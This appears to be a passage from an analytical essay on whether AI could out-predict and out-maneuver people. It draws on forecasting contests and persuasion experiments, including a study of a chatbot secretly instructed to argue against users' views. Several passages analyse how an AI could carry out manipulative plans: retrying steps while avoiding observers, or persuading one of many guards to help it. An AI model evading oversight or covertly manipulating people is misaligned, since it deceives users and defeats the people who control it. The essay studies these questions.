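Millner and Heyen find that a planner who can keep adjusting needs mostly short-range forecasts. This creates a further difficulty for Barak and Edelman, who expect AI to be strongest over short horizons. If an agent can reach a distant goal through a series of short-range forecasts and corrections, an advantage at short range becomes an advantage at long range too. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with AI advisers would have the same forecasts. The result would then depend on whether those people could act on the forecasts as quickly as a rival AI, and whether their advisers were as good as that AI.

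### Which premises do the critics deny?

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that no intelligence can predict a chaotic system beyond its prediction horizon. This limit implies that a superintelligence would have little advantage in shaping the future only if shaping the future requires such predictions and people already do nearly as well as anyone could without them.

Some critics reply that the argument would rule out human achievements too. People cannot forecast the weather a month ahead or predict each other's exact thoughts, yet they have travelled to the Moon and survived in Antarctica. These critics conclude that achieving difficult things doesn't require predicting chaotic events. Someone who agrees can still claim that AI couldn't achieve much more than people have, but would need to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding. That claim is hard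 to reconcile with science's continued progress.

Others point out that an AI only has to outperform people, so physical limits on performance matter only if people are already close to them. A small advantage may also be enough, as it is for a casino. A trader who predicts only 52% of short-term price movements correctly is almost certain to make money over 10,000 equal, independent bets at even odds.

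Heninger and Johnson themselves accept that AI could do much better than humans at many tasks. One critic imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. It would be far from omniscient, but few people would expect to win a contest against it.

The objection most relevant to manipulative plans is that a planner can choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable steps, or that leave room to recover when a step goes wrong. Suppose a plan requires 20 people in turn to react in a particular way, and each does so with probability 80%. If the planner starts the plan and then just waits, it succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If the planner can watch each step and try it up to three times, then even though the people are no more predictable, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and the whole plan with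 probability 85%.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts don't endanger the plan. If the planner can retry as often as it likes, but each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone who stops the plan, the chance of success is about 61%. If the chance of alerting someone is 50%, the chance of success falls to about 9%. The plan's success therefore depends much more on how closely other people watch than on how predictable each person is.

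A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay raised a similar objection. The reader argued that showing that elaborate strategies usually fail is not enough, because an AI needs to find only one that works. The objection is strong if the AI can tell in advance which strategy will work or can survive its failures. Otherwise the AI faces the same odds as anyone else with only one attempt.

### AI in forecasting contests

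Forecasting contests test part of this dispute by giving machines and skilled people the same questions. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considers the models close, partly because they have since solved important open problems in mathematics. On 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won the contest before September, when AI systems finished first and second, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

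Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Period | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
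| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in the summer is far too small to show that they were the better team. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. The bot team's result also depended on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

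Both sides would expect machines to tie with the best human forecasters. If forecasting has a low ceiling, people and machines should end up level just below it. Machines that are improving steadily and will soon pull ahead would also have to draw level first. The next few contests should help show which explanation is right, since only a low ceiling would keep the scores near zero while the models continue to improve.

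The comparison between AI and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, is less settled. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients. It reports that its superforecasters rightly ignored some misleading news about American interest rates, while an AI that follows the markets would have changed its forecast as they moved. It also cites a large lead over AI for Metaculus's professional forecasters, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

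Good Judgment's stronger point is that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. In the spring, for example, forecasters estimated how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of the year. The summer questions covered May to August. These contests therefore provide little evidence about forecasting over years or decades, where Barak and Edelman expect the advantage of intelligence to fade. A fair contest on 25-year questions that started today would not end until 2051.

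### Forecasting the effects of an action

A forecaster who can say how likely an event is may not know what would change it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute about this gap, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. One such question is how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. The researchers expected this ability to improve gradually and thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

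Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing an action, as Cheryl's diary could have misled her about bananas. For example, a bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the election. Bad economies would then follow opposition victories more often, even if the election result had no effect on the economy.

The forecaster can correct for this by comparing only cases where the economy was equally bad beforehand. Real elections involve many more background conditions, and ten yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Forecasting them all would be impractical for a person but easy for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method helps only if the forecaster includes the conditions that matter.

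Forecasts of an action's effects are difficult to test because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to get around this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can observe P(Y | do(a)) directly. The game is simpler than the real world, but it could show whether a system good at ordinary forecasts is also good at predicting the effects of actions.

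Forecasters have particular trouble predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one.

An agent that knows what an action would do still has to carry it out. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues against treating it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more stress than that essay did on how fast AI is improving. They expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug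 discovery while clinical trials still take years.

This limit would slow even a perfect forecaster and has nothing to do with chaos, but it is less fixed than a law of physics. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether better testing methods and rules could make trials faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

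### Changing opinions without predicting individuals

An AI that cannot act directly may try to persuade people to act for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals. They then had a text conversation, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics.

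| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It did not significantly improve their results. None of the 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were was higher than the AI's average. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

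The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so false claims may have been persuasive too.

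The AI models in the opinion experiments didn't need to simulate anyone's brain to persuade people. The researchers gave them all the same general strategy, which was to provide a lot of information. AI beat the human persuaders on all ten issues, and its lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners examined, such as people of different ages or political views. The AI could also read each reply before writing its next message, so it didn't have to predict the whole conversation in advance.

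An agent can change an average without knowing how any one person will react, just as a casino can rely on its profit without knowing who will win each bet. Suppose a conversation makes 30% of people switch to supporting a proposal and 9% switch to opposing it, and the persuader cannot tell in advance who will do which. If 10,000 people have the conversation and react independently, the proposal gains a net 2,100 supporters on average. The standard deviation is about 59, so in 95% of cases the gain will be between about 1,985 and 2,215, which is within about 6% of the average.

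These results count against the idea that manipulation requires detailed predictions of individuals. They don't show that an AI could make a chosen person do a particular thing. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. An AI that needed help from one specific guard would depend on its chance of persuading that guard, but it would be much more likely to succeed if any of a hundred guards could help, unless those who refused reported it.

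The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A persuader may therefore have to keep talking to people to make the change in their opinions last.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

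Participants in most persuasion experiments get paid to discuss a topic the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it, then for eight more. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

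The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect may have been zero. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions detected a covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

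Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. Adjusting for users who never saw the arguments doubles the estimated effect to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation also had only about 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

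Timing probably also matters. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward, but many users had seen the covert arguments days or weeks before the final survey. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the adjusted covert effect was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open one. The researchers warn against treating this as a causal estimate, because users' choice of topics determined who was in that group.

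By the measure introduced earlier, the company behind such a chatbot would have a control of about 0.01 over whether a typical user supports the policy if the chatbot argues covertly. The company's control would be about 0.21 if the chatbot can get the user into an open argument. Even the smaller figure could matter in a close vote. If 10,000 people vote independently and each has a 49.5% chance of supporting a proposal, the proposal has about a 16% chance of winning a majority. If covert persuasion raises each person's chance of supporting it to 50.5%, the proposal's chance of winning rises to 84%, which gives the company a control of 0.68 over the result.

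Real voters don't decide independently, because a scandal or a recession can sway many of them at once. If such events typically shift the vote by 3 percentage points either way, the same persuasion raises the chance of winning only from about 43% to 57%, a control of 0.13. The company would also have to know which votes would be close, or persuade people in all of them.

A company could try to gain more control by raising political topics more often or training its chatbot specifically to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not do. But users rated even their restrained version as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Outsiders could also detect such a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political.
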